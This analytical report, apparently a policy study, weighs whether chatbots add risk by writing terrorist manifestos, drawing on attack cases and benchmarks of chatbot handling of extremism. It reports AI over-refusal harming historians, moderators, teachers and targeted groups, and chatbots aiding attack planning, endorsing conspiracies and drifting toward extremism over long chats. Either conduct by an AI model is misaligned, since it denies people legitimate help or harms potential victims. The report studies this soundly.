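Even if the Christchurch attack caused later ones, its manifesto may not have been the main reason. Researchers whom Johnson consulted attribute the attack's influence to the number of deaths, the manifesto and, above all, the livestream. Kupper and colleagues also say that livestreams appear to be more powerful propaganda than manifestos, because they are more vivid and viewers don't need to know the language. They quote two other scholars, Macklin and Bjørgo, who described the Christchurch video as the attacker's message itself rather than a medium for it.

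Brian Levin, who founded a centre for the study of hate and extremism in California, says in Johnson's report that decades ago neo-Nazis often relied on "propaganda of the deed", expecting an attack to inspire imitators without any written explanation. Manifestos became more common after the Norwegian attack of 2011, when the internet had made them easy to distribute. They may have made attacks more likely to inspire imitators, but attacks could do so before manifestos were common.

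The forum where a manifesto is posted also affects its influence. Kupper and colleagues were able to compare announcements posted by seven of the attackers they studied. Six asked users to spread their material, and five thanked users for support, entertainment or information. A manifesto posted to such a forum reaches readers who have spent months hearing killers called "saints" and who will praise the next killer. The same text might have very little effect on someone who comes across it outside such a forum.

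The Terrorgram Collective is the most relevant case for judging new writing whose author has not carried out an attack. Its members wrote and distributed propaganda that celebrated other people's attacks. GPAHE says that the group influenced attackers in Slovakia and Brazil, and that reporters have linked it to 35 crimes, including stabbings, shootings and bomb plots. If that is right, a text can be dangerous even if its author has not killed anyone. But Terrorgram also offered its readers a community and a list of heroes, so its record does not show what effect the writing alone would have had.

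An experiment could separate these influences by giving some people a manifesto, others a video and others neither. No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of reading an attacker's manifesto on violence, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve one. The nearest studies measure attitudes. In *Vaccinating Against Hate* (2022), Braddock had 357 people read left-wing or right-wing extremist propaganda, after warning some of them about the arguments it would use. The people he had warned found the extremist group less credible and were less inclined to support it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain propaganda to the public, but the study could not measure the effect of the propaganda itself because everyone in it read some.

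Even a better experiment on attitudes would not show whether manifestos help to cause further attacks. With a few hundred volunteers, it could detect whether a manifesto makes the average reader slightly more hostile to immigrants, but it would almost certainly not include anyone like the one reader in 200,000 who might carry out an attack.

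## What a language model adds to texts that already circulate

Anyone who wants a manifesto can already find one, and the Buffalo attacker copied much of his own from the Christchurch text. A model that writes manifesto-style text therefore adds to the danger only if its text does something that existing manifestos can't, or if it reaches people who would not have looked for a manifesto. This added risk could be small even if manifestos are very dangerous.

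A model might add risk in six ways. It could write well for someone who writes badly, translate, tailor the message to a particular reader or local grievance, produce large volumes of text, produce text that matches no known file, or act as a partner who approves a user's drafts over several months. There is good evidence that models can write fluent propaganda. The evidence for most of the other ways comes from experiments on political propaganda or from crimes that had little to do with propaganda.

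### Fluent writing and translation

Researchers have known since 2020 that models can write competent extremist prose. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on narratives and topics from the extreme right. They judged its output for ideological consistency, accuracy and credibility, and found it much better than the output of GPT-2, its predecessor. GPT-3 could imitate conversations between extremists, and also informational and persuasive writing. McGuffie and Newhouse thought such text could help to radicalise people, but they did not measure its effect on readers.

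In a later study, *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, Baele, Naserian and Katz (2025) showed experts AI-generated imitations of paragraphs from Islamic State magazines and of posts from forums for incels, men who resent women for not sleeping with them. The fakes scored highly for credibility and confused some of the leading experts in the field. Text that passes as genuine may still persuade no one. Real propaganda is often dull and repetitive, and a fake may fool an expert because it is too.

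Current models write fluently and far better than GPT-3 did, but it is unclear whether bad writing ever held an attacker back. The El Paso attacker released four pages, the Buffalo attacker copied other people's writing, and both found readers because they had killed people. A propagandist who doesn't attack anyone has only his writing to attract readers, so he would probably gain more from a fluent model than an attacker would.

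The evidence on translation comes mostly from fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. An extremist could do the same. But attackers in Norway, Germany and Sweden had all drawn on the Christchurch attacker by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so language did not stop the most interested readers, who also had free translation software. A model probably improves on that software most with slang and jokes, which matter because the Christchurch manifesto is full of internet humour.

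### Persuasion

Some experiments have compared generated propaganda with real propaganda, which is the right way to judge added risk. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and Grossman, 2024) found that articles from GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as real-world propaganda. When people edited the instructions and picked the best results, the generated articles were on average as persuasive as the originals or more so. The model's main advantage was producing articles more cheaply and with less effort.

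Researchers were able to study the same thing outside the laboratory because a Russian-backed website began using AI partway through its existence. According to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, the range of topics on the site nearly doubled after the change. The researchers then had 880 Americans read articles about the invasion of Ukraine published either before or after the site adopted AI. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they agreed with the articles or how credible they found the site.

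Both studies suggest that a generated article persuades about as well as one that a competent propagandist writes. If that holds for manifestos, a model would add little for someone who can already copy a persuasive one. However, neither study used text that calls for violence, and readers may well react differently to such text than to an article on foreign policy.

The most relevant experiments involve conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, after telling the model to argue either for or against it. The researchers used several leading models with their ordinary safeguards in place, but gave them instructions that allowed lying.

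The models could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, and the experiments showed no consistent advantage for the truth. People whom a model had argued into a conspiracy theory found it more informative and collaborative than people whom a model had argued out of one, and they came away trusting AI more. Encouragingly, arguing against a theory produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for one.

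These results concern belief among undecided people, and almost nobody who believes in the Great Replacement ever attacks anyone. Still, they point to an advantage that a chatbot has over a text like the Christchurch manifesto, which can't respond when a reader doubts a claim. A chatbot set up to argue for the Great Replacement with strangers is therefore probably more dangerous than another document making the same case. To measure how much more, researchers would have to compare the conversation with a well-written article that made the same arguments.

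The paper's title also suggests a safeguard short of refusal, since it says AI promotes conspiracy theories effectively "unless it is truth constrained". A model restricted to true statements could still argue the demographic part of the Great Replacement where census figures support it, but it could not assert that there is a plot behind the change. OpenAI's rules allow a user to remove this safeguard by explicitly overriding the model's default of truthfulness. A truth requirement would also not be enough by itself, because a writer can mislead people by carefully selecting accurate crime reports.

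### Fitting the message to a place or a reader

The El Paso and Buffalo attackers adapted the theory to new victims without help from AI. In seconds, a model could adapt it to any town with a new mosque or a closed factory, adding local names and events that make an imported theory sound like news. A person would have to know the town or spend an afternoon reading about it. This seems to be a real addition, although nobody appears to have measured whether local detail makes such texts more effective.

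VOX-Pol's *Grievance, Pseudohistory, and AI* warns that a model could mix fact with fiction and move from mild to open extremism so gradually that the reader does not notice. It compares this with an extremist novel whose author held back open racial slurs until the latter half, when readers may have become desensitised. The technique therefore predates AI, but a model makes it easier to use and, in a conversation, could adjust the pace to each reader.

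### Volume and unfamiliar files

A model can produce a thousand manifestos in the time it takes a person to write one, but the number of readers doesn't grow to match. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate operation built around a supposed community of experts based in Israel, with copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia. The operation appears to have reached relatively small audiences. Extremist forums already contain hundreds of texts, so a new one has to compete with them for readers.

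Volume could still help a propagandist indirectly, because someone with more drafts can be more selective. The articles that did best for Goldstein and colleagues were ones that people had selected from the model's output. Goldstein has warned against assuming too much from results like his. Hanks reported for The Debrief that Goldstein said a campaign's use of AI does not show that the campaign works.

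New wording also gets past the fingerprints that companies share. Rewording the Christchurch manifesto, which has about 17,000 words, would take a person days. A model could do it in minutes and produce a different version for every upload. A platform would then have to judge each version by its content. This risk follows from how fingerprinting works, whether or not extremists have exploited it yet. A disguised version may lose some of its appeal, however, because it would not easily carry the authority that, in the view of New Zealand's censors, the murders gave the original.

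### A partner over months: the Pirkkala stabbing

A chatbot might also give a lonely person some of the support that the two San Diego attackers got from each other and earlier attackers got from a forum. A model that praised each draft of a manifesto might keep someone committed who would otherwise have lost interest. Existing texts can't do this, so if it happens, the model adds nearly all of the risk.

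The usual example is a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, where a 16-year-old boy attacked three 14-year-old girls on 20 May 2025. Their injuries were superficial. GNET (2025) reports that he had emailed a manifesto to the newspaper Iltalehti just before the attack. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, citing GNET's analysis, reports that he had spent months using a chatbot to refine the manifesto and his plan.

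*Prompted to Harm* (Solea, 2025) describes a single page of bullet points in which the boy wrote that he had prepared for six months, reportedly with some use of ChatGPT. About half of the page concerns his plan. Solea mentions reports that ChatGPT helped him write the document, but calls it "plausible, though not confirmed" that the chatbot structured his checklist or rephrased other parts. She adds that no technology can reliably tell which parts of such a text a chatbot wrote. The boy's description of himself as an existentialist may also have come from the model.

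The court case gives firmer evidence, but about research rather than writing. Police said the boy had made hundreds of searches using AI, including on mass killings, police procedures, human anatomy and manifestos, according to Yle's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*. The court found that he had committed three attempted murders but did not punish him, because a psychiatric evaluation had found that he was not criminally responsible. The health authority ordered him into psychiatric care. According to MTV Uutiset, a Finnish news service, the court concluded that he wanted to kill the girls and to become famous for it.

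The chatbot helped the boy with research and may have helped him write. The public evidence does not show that it approved drafts for months. The manifesto is also a poor example of what a model can do for a propagandist. It states almost no grievance and names no enemy, and the boy's stated motive was to do something "significant" and "exciting". It does not belong to the tradition of the Christchurch text, although the wish for fame is common to both.

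If research was the main contribution, a rule against writing manifestos would have made little difference, but refusing to help plan violence might have helped. His searches about manifestos may have looked just like a student's. They were alarming because of the hundreds of other searches around them. A system that detected the whole pattern would have been more likely to identify him than one that refused every question about manifestos, and it would not have turned the student away.

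### Other attacks in 2025 and 2026

Later cases raise the same difficulty. In February 2026 an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The family of a critically wounded child sued OpenAI and, according to Security Management, claims that ChatGPT gave the attacker guidance and acted as a counsellor, confidant and ally. If true, this would be closer to the feared partnership between attacker and chatbot than anything known about Pirkkala. But it is an allegation in a lawsuit, and it concerns the attack rather than a manifesto.

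OpenAI had already banned the attacker for breaking its usage policies but had not told the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. The attacker opened a second account. A ban, like a refusal, can therefore fail when a determined user starts again.

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports his claim that the accused man had asked ChatGPT about weapons and when the campus would be busy. This too is practical help with an attack. None of these three cases shows that a model turned a weak manifesto into an effective one.

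Using a chatbot can leave evidence behind. The Finnish police had hundreds of the boy's searches to examine, which they would not have had if he had used library books. Baele (2026) argues in the handbook chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence* that AI strengthens both extremists and strong states. One drawback of refusing is that a user whom ChatGPT turns away may switch to a model on his own computer, where no company can see what he asks, although OpenAI will still have seen the original request.

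### OpenAI's promised safety report

The companies have the records that could settle much of this. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI published a post about violence prevention titled "Community safety report and new protections for teens". The post promises a first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and a new one every six months. The report is supposed to describe how well the safeguards work, with anonymised examples and relevant data.

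The post's only enforcement figure is a total of more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not say how many led to arrests, how the total compared with earlier quarters, or how many users the referrals involved. Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI gave no counts of banned accounts or of chats that ChatGPT has ended. The total could mean that dangerous users are rare, or that OpenAI misses most of them.

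OpenAI says the referrals help to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news stories in support. One is about a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of using ChatGPT to discuss killing his son and attacking police officers. He denies guilt. According to Rijo, the farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed and left out ChatGPT's replies. Most public accounts of these cases also lack the model's replies, and without them nobody can work out what the model contributed.

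Under one of its new limits on discussing past attacks, ChatGPT will avoid certain comparisons of harm. IT之家's *OpenAI：ChatGPT可自动终止表现出暴力执念的对话* (2026) says these comparisons could add to the attackers' notoriety, which supports reading the limit as an attempt to deny killers fame.

The first report would help with the question of manifestos only if it included how often people ask for propaganda, how much the model writes before it stops, and what people do after a refusal. OpenAI has not promised to publish any of this, and it will decide for itself which findings are "meaningful" enough to publish.

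### Copying without AI, and what a company answers for

A sceptic who doubts that language models add risk can point out that the whole chain of imitation from the Norwegian attacker to the Buffalo attacker was complete before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. These men relied on earlier texts and online forums. If a chatbot had refused the Buffalo attacker, he could have copied the same 11,000 words. Open-weight models are also still available. McGuffie and Newhouse foresaw this in 2020, when they judged OpenAI's precautions strong but warned that "unregulated copycat technology" could get around them. Users already move between products, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse its models may use different models at different stages of their work.

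Refusals may still stop casual users. Suppose a chatbot refuses a hundred people who ask for a manifesto-style text, and seventy get one elsewhere while thirty give up. The thirty were probably the least committed, and perhaps none of them would ever have hurt anyone. But a bored teenager among them might have posted the text on a forum as a joke, and someone there might have taken it seriously. If the forum already has seventy similar texts, though, thirty more may make no difference to its readers.

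The printer's reason for turning away a leaflet that calls for murder does not depend on such estimates. A company is also responsible for what its own product writes, and the fact that another product would have written the same thing is no excuse. If every developer accepted that excuse, none would refuse, and propaganda would be easier to get. Florida's attorney general has made a legal version of this argument by comparing ChatGPT with a human adviser. OpenAI answers that the chatbot is "not responsible" for the mass shooting, according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting. OpenAI says bot "not responsible"* (2026).

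The legal version does not transfer easily to manifestos, because Florida is investigating alleged help with a particular attack, and an American can usually write and publish a manifesto without committing a crime. The moral version transfers better. A website that hosts a manifesto stores what somebody else wrote, but when a user types one sentence and receives ten pages, the company's product wrote nearly all of the text. The company bears less of the responsibility when the user contributes more, and very little if the model only translates a passage so that a moderator can decide whether to remove it.

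A company that relies on this argument should not present its refusals as a way of preventing attacks, because the argument would hold even if they prevented none. But under this argument, the company needs less evidence to justify refusing to write new propaganda. Few people have a legitimate use for a new manifesto, so if the company is wrong about the added risk, its refusal does little harm except to some novelists and researchers.

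## How well models tell propaganda from analysis, and what their errors cost

A manifesto and a good history of it can share most of their words. Both will discuss invasion, birth rates and Jews, and the historian will probably quote the attacker. But the historian only reports the claims that the attacker asserts. Philosophers call this the difference between mentioning words and using them.

Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, gave language models posts that quoted hateful or false statements to rebut them. The models often classified these posts as hate speech or misinformation, but they made fewer mistakes when the researchers added instructions explaining the difference between making a statement and quoting it.

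Current models interpret text much better than those earlier models did. But nobody appears to have published a test that pairs requests for manifesto-style text with requests for analysis and counts both kinds of error. Most available tests measure only one kind.

### Direct questions, summaries and scripts

Even fairly old models handled direct questions about the Great Replacement well. For *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories in late 2024, as a casually curious user might. Ten of the questions concerned the Great Replacement. According to the *Supplementary Materials for “Just Asking Questions”*, nine of these ten were leading questions, most of which assumed some part of the theory was true.

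The chatbots regularly replied with facts that contradict the theory. They also expressed disapproval more often than for most other theories, especially when a question blamed Jewish elites. The result on disapproval is less certain, because it was what the two people who coded the answers agreed about least. The researchers found no case in which a chatbot avoided a question because it concerned a racist theory. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a stock refusal to 36 of its 88 questions, but it was mainly avoiding American politics.

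Models do worse when a user asks for something other than an answer. For ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), researchers behaved like average users, without trying to defeat the safeguards, in more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025. According to Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Was the Henry Ford*, ADL scored the models on whether they could "detect and educate against" harmful or false theories. The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* reports overall scores from 80 out of 100 for Claude to 21 for Grok.

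The models tended to do worst on extremist material, better on hostility to Israel and Zionists, and best on traditional claims about Jews, such as that they control the media. Across tasks, they did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries. Grok came last overall, although Gizmodo reports that it largely passed the survey questions. A model can therefore reject a claim when asked about it directly, yet repeat it without comment in another task. In one of ADL's examples, a model wrote a propaganda script for YouTube in which the presenter blamed Jewish bankers for every major economic collapse.

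The summaries are harder to judge. ADL failed a model if it summarised a document's arguments for Jewish control of finance without saying that the theory was harmful or giving counterarguments. But a summary normally reports what a document argues, and a moderator with two hundred such documents to sort wants an accurate account of each, without a rebuttal. A summary that attributes the arguments to the document would probably count as factual discussion under OpenAI's rules. ADL's complaint is much stronger when the model gives the arguments as its own, or when the reader is a teenager who has just found the document and does not know what it is. The low scores for summaries therefore partly reflect ADL's choice of standard, because some of the answers it counts as wrongly complying are correct by another standard.

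### Long conversations

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, tested how ten chatbots respond as a conversation continues. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) reports on 1,800 responses. Two analysts each held conversations of up to ten turns about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, posing as a curious user, a committed believer or a believer who wanted to act. They scored each response from 1 (no risk) to 5 (endorses or assists harm).

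Nine of the ten chatbots were mainstream products, including three "companions" sold as artificial friends. One in 30 of these nine chatbots' responses, 54 in all, scored 4 or more, and the three companions produced 33 of them. Responses that scored this high more often endorsed a conspiracy theory than incited violence. About a fifth of the mainstream chatbots' responses agreed with the user without challenging anything.

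The average risk score rose from 1.6 on the first turn to 2.1 on the tenth. Nomi, one of the companions, sometimes rejected an extremist claim early in a conversation but adopted it by the end. The chatbots were about as careful with the user who wanted to act as with the curious one, with average scores of 1.7 and 1.8. A one-question test would miss most of this, and would also miss a user who requests a manifesto in harmless-looking parts.

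Six model families appear in both the ADL and ISD tests, and the results do not match.

| Model family | ADL score (higher is better) | Dukić and colleagues: average risk (lower is better) | Responses scored 4 or 5, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 80 | 1.1 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 57 | 1.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 50 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 49 | 1.9 | 14 |
| Llama | 31 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Grok | 21 | 1.3 | 2 |

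Claude did best in both tests, but Grok was last in one and second in the other. xAI may have changed the model between the two tests. ADL's test also included summaries, scripts and images, while ISD's used only conversation. ADL wanted the models to educate the user, whereas ISD assessed whether a response would bring the user closer to harm. Neither test's scores alone are therefore enough to establish a model's general safety on extremism.

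The numbers are also out of date. Gizmodo lists Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 among the models in ADL's index. ISD tested newer versions of some of these, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, and their makers have since replaced those too. The results still help show which tasks are difficult, because summaries and long conversations probably remain harder than direct questions.

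### Open-weight and fringe models

Models' responses vary more by developer than by the subject of the conversation. The tenth chatbot ISD tested was Arya, from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Of Arya's 180 responses, 162 scored 4 or 5, three times as many as the nine mainstream chatbots together. Arya often added conspiracy claims that the user had not mentioned.

Results for open-weight models are less extreme but uneven. ADL's *The Safety Divide* tested 17 of these models on ten prompts, ten times each, for a total of 1,700 responses. Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025) dates the tests to September 2025. No model refused a prompt built on an old antisemitic story about a global conspiracy. A request for Holocaust denial produced harmful content 14 per cent of the time. Practical questions about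 weapons and places, which have little to do with writing, produced it most often. ADL calls the study exploratory, and some of the models were so small that their answers were partly nonsense.

### Recognising a user's intention

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test whether chatbots would help someone plan an attack. Its researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and ran 18 scenarios on ten chatbots in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that they collected 720 responses and published the results in March 2026. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Security Management reports that Perplexity helped every time, while Claude discouraged the user in 76 per cent of its responses.

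These figures measure practical help, so they do not show whether the same chatbots would write a manifesto. They are relevant to whether models can infer a user's purpose, because the researchers included clues, such as racist remarks, that should have changed how a chatbot read the surrounding questions. Most of the chatbots helped anyway. Repeating the conversations without the clues would show whether the chatbots that refused had recognised the user's intention or would have refused anyone who asked the same questions.

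### Why a score that rewards refusal cannot detect wrongful refusal

ADL published the formula it used for the open-weight models, and the formula has a flaw that many safety tests share. It combines three rates: how often a model refuses (R), how often it gives harmful content (H), and how often it seems to evade its own rules (E), for example by calling dangerous material educational. With *a* as the weight on refusal and *b* as the weight on evasion, the score is:

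score = *a*R + *b*(1 − E) + (1 − *a* − *b*)(1 − H)

A model that refuses everything has R = 1, E = 0 and H = 0, so it scores *a* + *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*) = 1, a perfect result whatever the weights are. A model that answers every prompt accurately and harmlessly has R = 0, E = 0 and H = 0, so it scores only 1 − *a*, which is 0.6 if refusal has a weight of 0.4.

In practice, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored 0.99 largely because it refused nearly every prompt. ADL recognised the problem, left the model out of most of its results, and wrote that a safe model also "engages and redirects users". ADL also gave refusal less weight for some prompts, such as those a user presented as research, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

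ADL's method of detecting harmful content and evasion makes the problem worse. Its software searched for words such as "murder" and "racist", so an accurate sentence about a racist who murdered ten people in Buffalo could count against the model. The phrase "I'm just explaining, not endorsing" and others like it counted as evasion, although an honest explanation might well include them. ADL's researchers also reviewed responses by hand, and they acknowledge they may have misclassified some.

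OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 82 per cent of the time and scored 0.94. The newer GPT-5 refused 69 per cent of the time and scored 0.75, and its harmful content rate was 26 per cent, compared with zero for GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give partial or general answers where GPT-4o would refuse. On one prompt, GPT-5 usually left out the opening warning and dealt with the antisemitic ideas within the answer. That could make the answer more educational or more harmful as propaganda, and counting keywords cannot distinguish between the two. ADL itself concluded that the lower score might not mean poorer responses.

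A better formula would not be enough. To find wrongful refusals, a tester also has to include requests that a model should answer and count how many it declines. ISD avoided rewarding refusal, but its analysts always played someone with a hostile premise, never a teacher preparing a lesson.

### Tests of wrongful refusal

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, tests whether models refuse safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. It contains 250 such prompts, along with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a computer program, and others ask about violent historical events. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of the safe prompts outright and another 22 per cent in part, apparently because it reacted to words like "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence.

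OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues released in 2024, is much larger. They used language models to turn harmful requests into about 80,000 harmless ones that still sound alarming, in ten categories including hate and violence. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9, so much of their apparent safety came from a general tendency to refuse.

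Newer models do much better on such tests. Developers now publish their own figures in system cards, the reports they release with new models. Anthropic's cards for its 2025 models give refusal rates below 1 per cent for harmless requests. But a low average can hide a high refusal rate on one subject, just as it can hide political bias. Suppose that 2 per cent of the harmless requests in a test are about extremism, such as questions about the Christchurch attack, and a model refuses a quarter of those. If it refused nothing else, its developer could truthfully report an overall rate of 0.5 per cent. Developers could show whether their models have this problem by publishing a separate rate for extremism.

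Most of these benchmarks also use requests that people can easily classify, such as a question about killing a Python process. A request for a fictional killer's monologue is difficult for people too, and a low refusal rate on the easy requests gives little indication of how a model would handle it.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow their developers' published rules. They wrote prompts for more than 100 rules, collected answers from 16 models by six developers, and had each developer's own model judge whether the answers complied. They found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent. This method can also detect wrongful refusals, because a rule may require a model to answer. Its weakness is that a developer's model that misapplies the rule on extremism when answering may misapply it in the same way when judging.

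Refusals can also follow a political pattern. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested whether ten commercial models would write material criticising governments and their leaders. (Meta set up the Board to review its decisions about content.) The models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was a repressive government. The test did not involve manifestos, but it shows that models can be most likely to refuse the legitimate political writing that people most need to do.

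### How a small error rate adds up

Even an accurate model can refuse far more legitimate requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are probably rare. No company has published the data needed to calculate the real numbers, so every figure in this example is an assumption.

Suppose people send a chatbot one million requests a month that mention the three attacks, the attackers' manifestos or the Great Replacement. Of these, 1,000 ask for new propaganda and the other 999,000 are legitimate. Suppose also that the model refuses 95 per cent of the harmful requests and only 1 per cent of the legitimate ones.

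The model then stops 950 requests for propaganda and wrongly refuses 9,990 others, more than ten for each one it stops. If 70 per cent of the people who wanted propaganda get it elsewhere, the refusals keep it from only 285 people, with about 35 wrongful refusals for each.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If one request in 100 were harmful, the model would stop 9,500 harmful requests and wrongly refuse 9,900 harmless ones. The two numbers would also be roughly equal with the original mix if the rate of wrongful refusal fell to 0.1 per cent. When few people ask about a subject with bad intentions, a developer can do more good by reducing that rate than by catching the last few harmful requests.

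Ten wrongful refusals for each piece of propaganda blocked may still be acceptable, because a teacher who is refused loses a few minutes, while a new manifesto could conceivably contribute to a murder. Supporters of wide refusal are right that the two errors aren't equally serious and that a ratio alone can't settle the policy.

But refusing by topic does much worse on the same numbers. A model that refused all one million requests would stop the remaining 50 requests for propaganda and turn away another 989,010 legitimate ones, which is nearly 20,000 more wrongful refusals for each additional propaganda request stopped. Someone could consistently accept the first trade-off and reject this one.

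### Who pays for a wrongful refusal

Most people who are wrongly refused lose little, since they can rephrase the question or open an encyclopedia. Wrongful refusals do more harm to people whose work requires the material itself. A historian comparing the Christchurch and Buffalo manifestos, for example, needs to know which passages match and what the second attacker changed. She will at least know to look elsewhere if a model refuses outright, but she may not realise anything is missing if it gives her a vague account that leaves out the ideology.

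Journalists have less time. A reporter with only an unverified manifesto, as after the San Diego attack, has to work out whether it is consistent with what officials have said and how much of it comes from earlier attackers. A model could help with both. A refusal makes the reporter more likely to repeat a false claim or miss a copied one, and it doesn't stop the attackers' admirers from reading the original.

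Wrongly refusing a moderator's request can keep propaganda online longer, even though the refusal is meant to limit its spread. For example, a moderator might ask a model to translate a post that she suspects praises the El Paso attacker. If the model declines because the post is extremist, the post stays up, where other users can read it, until she finds another translator.

A model may refuse a teacher's request in front of her class, or the software her school bought may not discuss the subject at all. Her pupils can still encounter the Great Replacement as a joke or a meme. They need to recognise it even when it isn't named, which is difficult to teach without showing how the argument works.

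The people the attackers wanted to kill have the strongest reason to ask about this propaganda. Someone who helps run a mosque may want to know whether a leaflet left on its doorstep repeats the Christchurch attacker's ideas, and a Jewish parent may want to know what a joke told by their child's classmate means. A cautious model will refuse to answer because of the words their questions contain.

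Some evidence suggests that models treat these groups differently. In 2024 Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked models what emotions people of different religions would feel in various situations. The models refused 56 per cent of the prompts about Jewish people. The researchers called this stigmatisation, because a model that treats any mention of a group as dangerous excludes that group from ordinary conversation. Dukić and colleagues found a much weaker pattern in the same direction. Mainstream chatbots broke off 3.9 per cent of exchanges about antisemitism, compared with 0.9 per cent of those about migrants. But the users in these exchanges were hostile, so breaking off may sometimes have been sensible.

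### Readers who would have met a rebuttal

A refusal also has a downside when the person asking half-believes the theory. For *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue against the theory, while others discussed an unrelated subject with it.

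Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average among people who had discussed it with the model, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged one misleading and none false. In later experiments the same researchers varied the model's instructions, and the effect largely disappeared only when they stopped it from using facts and evidence. People seem to have changed their minds because the model answered the points they had raised, which a pamphlet written for a general audience cannot do.

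The experiments do not show that answering questions prevents attacks. Most participants still believed their theory to some degree, and very few believers in any conspiracy theory are violent. The participants had also agreed to talk to a chatbot for a study, whereas someone who wants praise for his views can end the chat at the first objection. Later work by Costello and others showed that a model can argue people into a conspiracy theory as well as out of one, so the benefit depends on the model disputing the claim.

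The Great Replacement is also harder to rebut than many theories because its demographic claim is true in some places. A model that denies everything will not persuade anyone who has seen the census figures. It has to concede what is true and explain why falling birth rates and immigration are not evidence of a plot. Tone may matter as well. FitzGerald and colleagues cite the view that corrections without empathy can alienate the people they are meant to reach. That is a reason to worry about how often the chatbots in their audit expressed disapproval.

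Still, mainstream models usually push back. In ISD's conversations about migrants, 56 per cent of mainstream responses clearly challenged or redirected the user, and another 16 per cent offered counterarguments or other perspectives. Only 1 per cent encouraged him. Dukić and colleagues conclude that refusing is often not enough, because it leaves the user's beliefs unchanged and he can ask another chatbot the same question.

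One of those chatbots is Arya, which Gab released through Apple's and Google's app stores in February 2026. When ISD's analysts posed as a user who was only curious, 97 per cent of Arya's responses encouraged extremist ideas or added to them. Nobody knows how many people try a chatbot like Arya after another one refuses to answer. Those who do will almost certainly get propaganda, when the chatbot that refused would probably have given them a rebuttal if it had answered.

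## Which requests the history justifies refusing, and which it does not

Someone who gets a refusal from one chatbot may take the question to another that answers with propaganda, so a developer should know what each refusal is meant to prevent. The table shows how a model would handle thirteen kinds of request under each of the three views. Wide refusal here means keeping the manifestos and imitations of them out of circulation. Narrow refusal means the strict version, in which a model writes anything an American may legally publish.

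| Request | Wide refusal | Refusal by purpose | Narrow refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral account of an attack | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Why the attackers believed what they did | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Comparison of the three manifestos | Answer, quoting little | Answer | Answer |
| Classroom exercise on propaganda | Help, with old examples | Help | Help |
| Summary of a manifesto the user pastes in | Summarise cautiously | Summarise | Summarise |
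| Translation of the same text | Refuse | Translate only as part of an analysis | Translate |
| Full text of a manifesto on demand | Refuse | Refuse | Provide |
| New manifesto in the same style | Refuse | Refuse | Write |
| The same for a novel's villain | Refuse | Write the scene, with fragments | Write |
| Synthetic examples for a detector | Vetted researchers only | Refuse new propaganda, help otherwise | Write |
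| Essay that the Great Replacement is true, without violence | Refuse | Disputed | Write |
| Op-ed for much lower immigration | Write | Write | Write |
| User who says the attackers were right | Talk and disagree | Talk and disagree | Talk and disagree |

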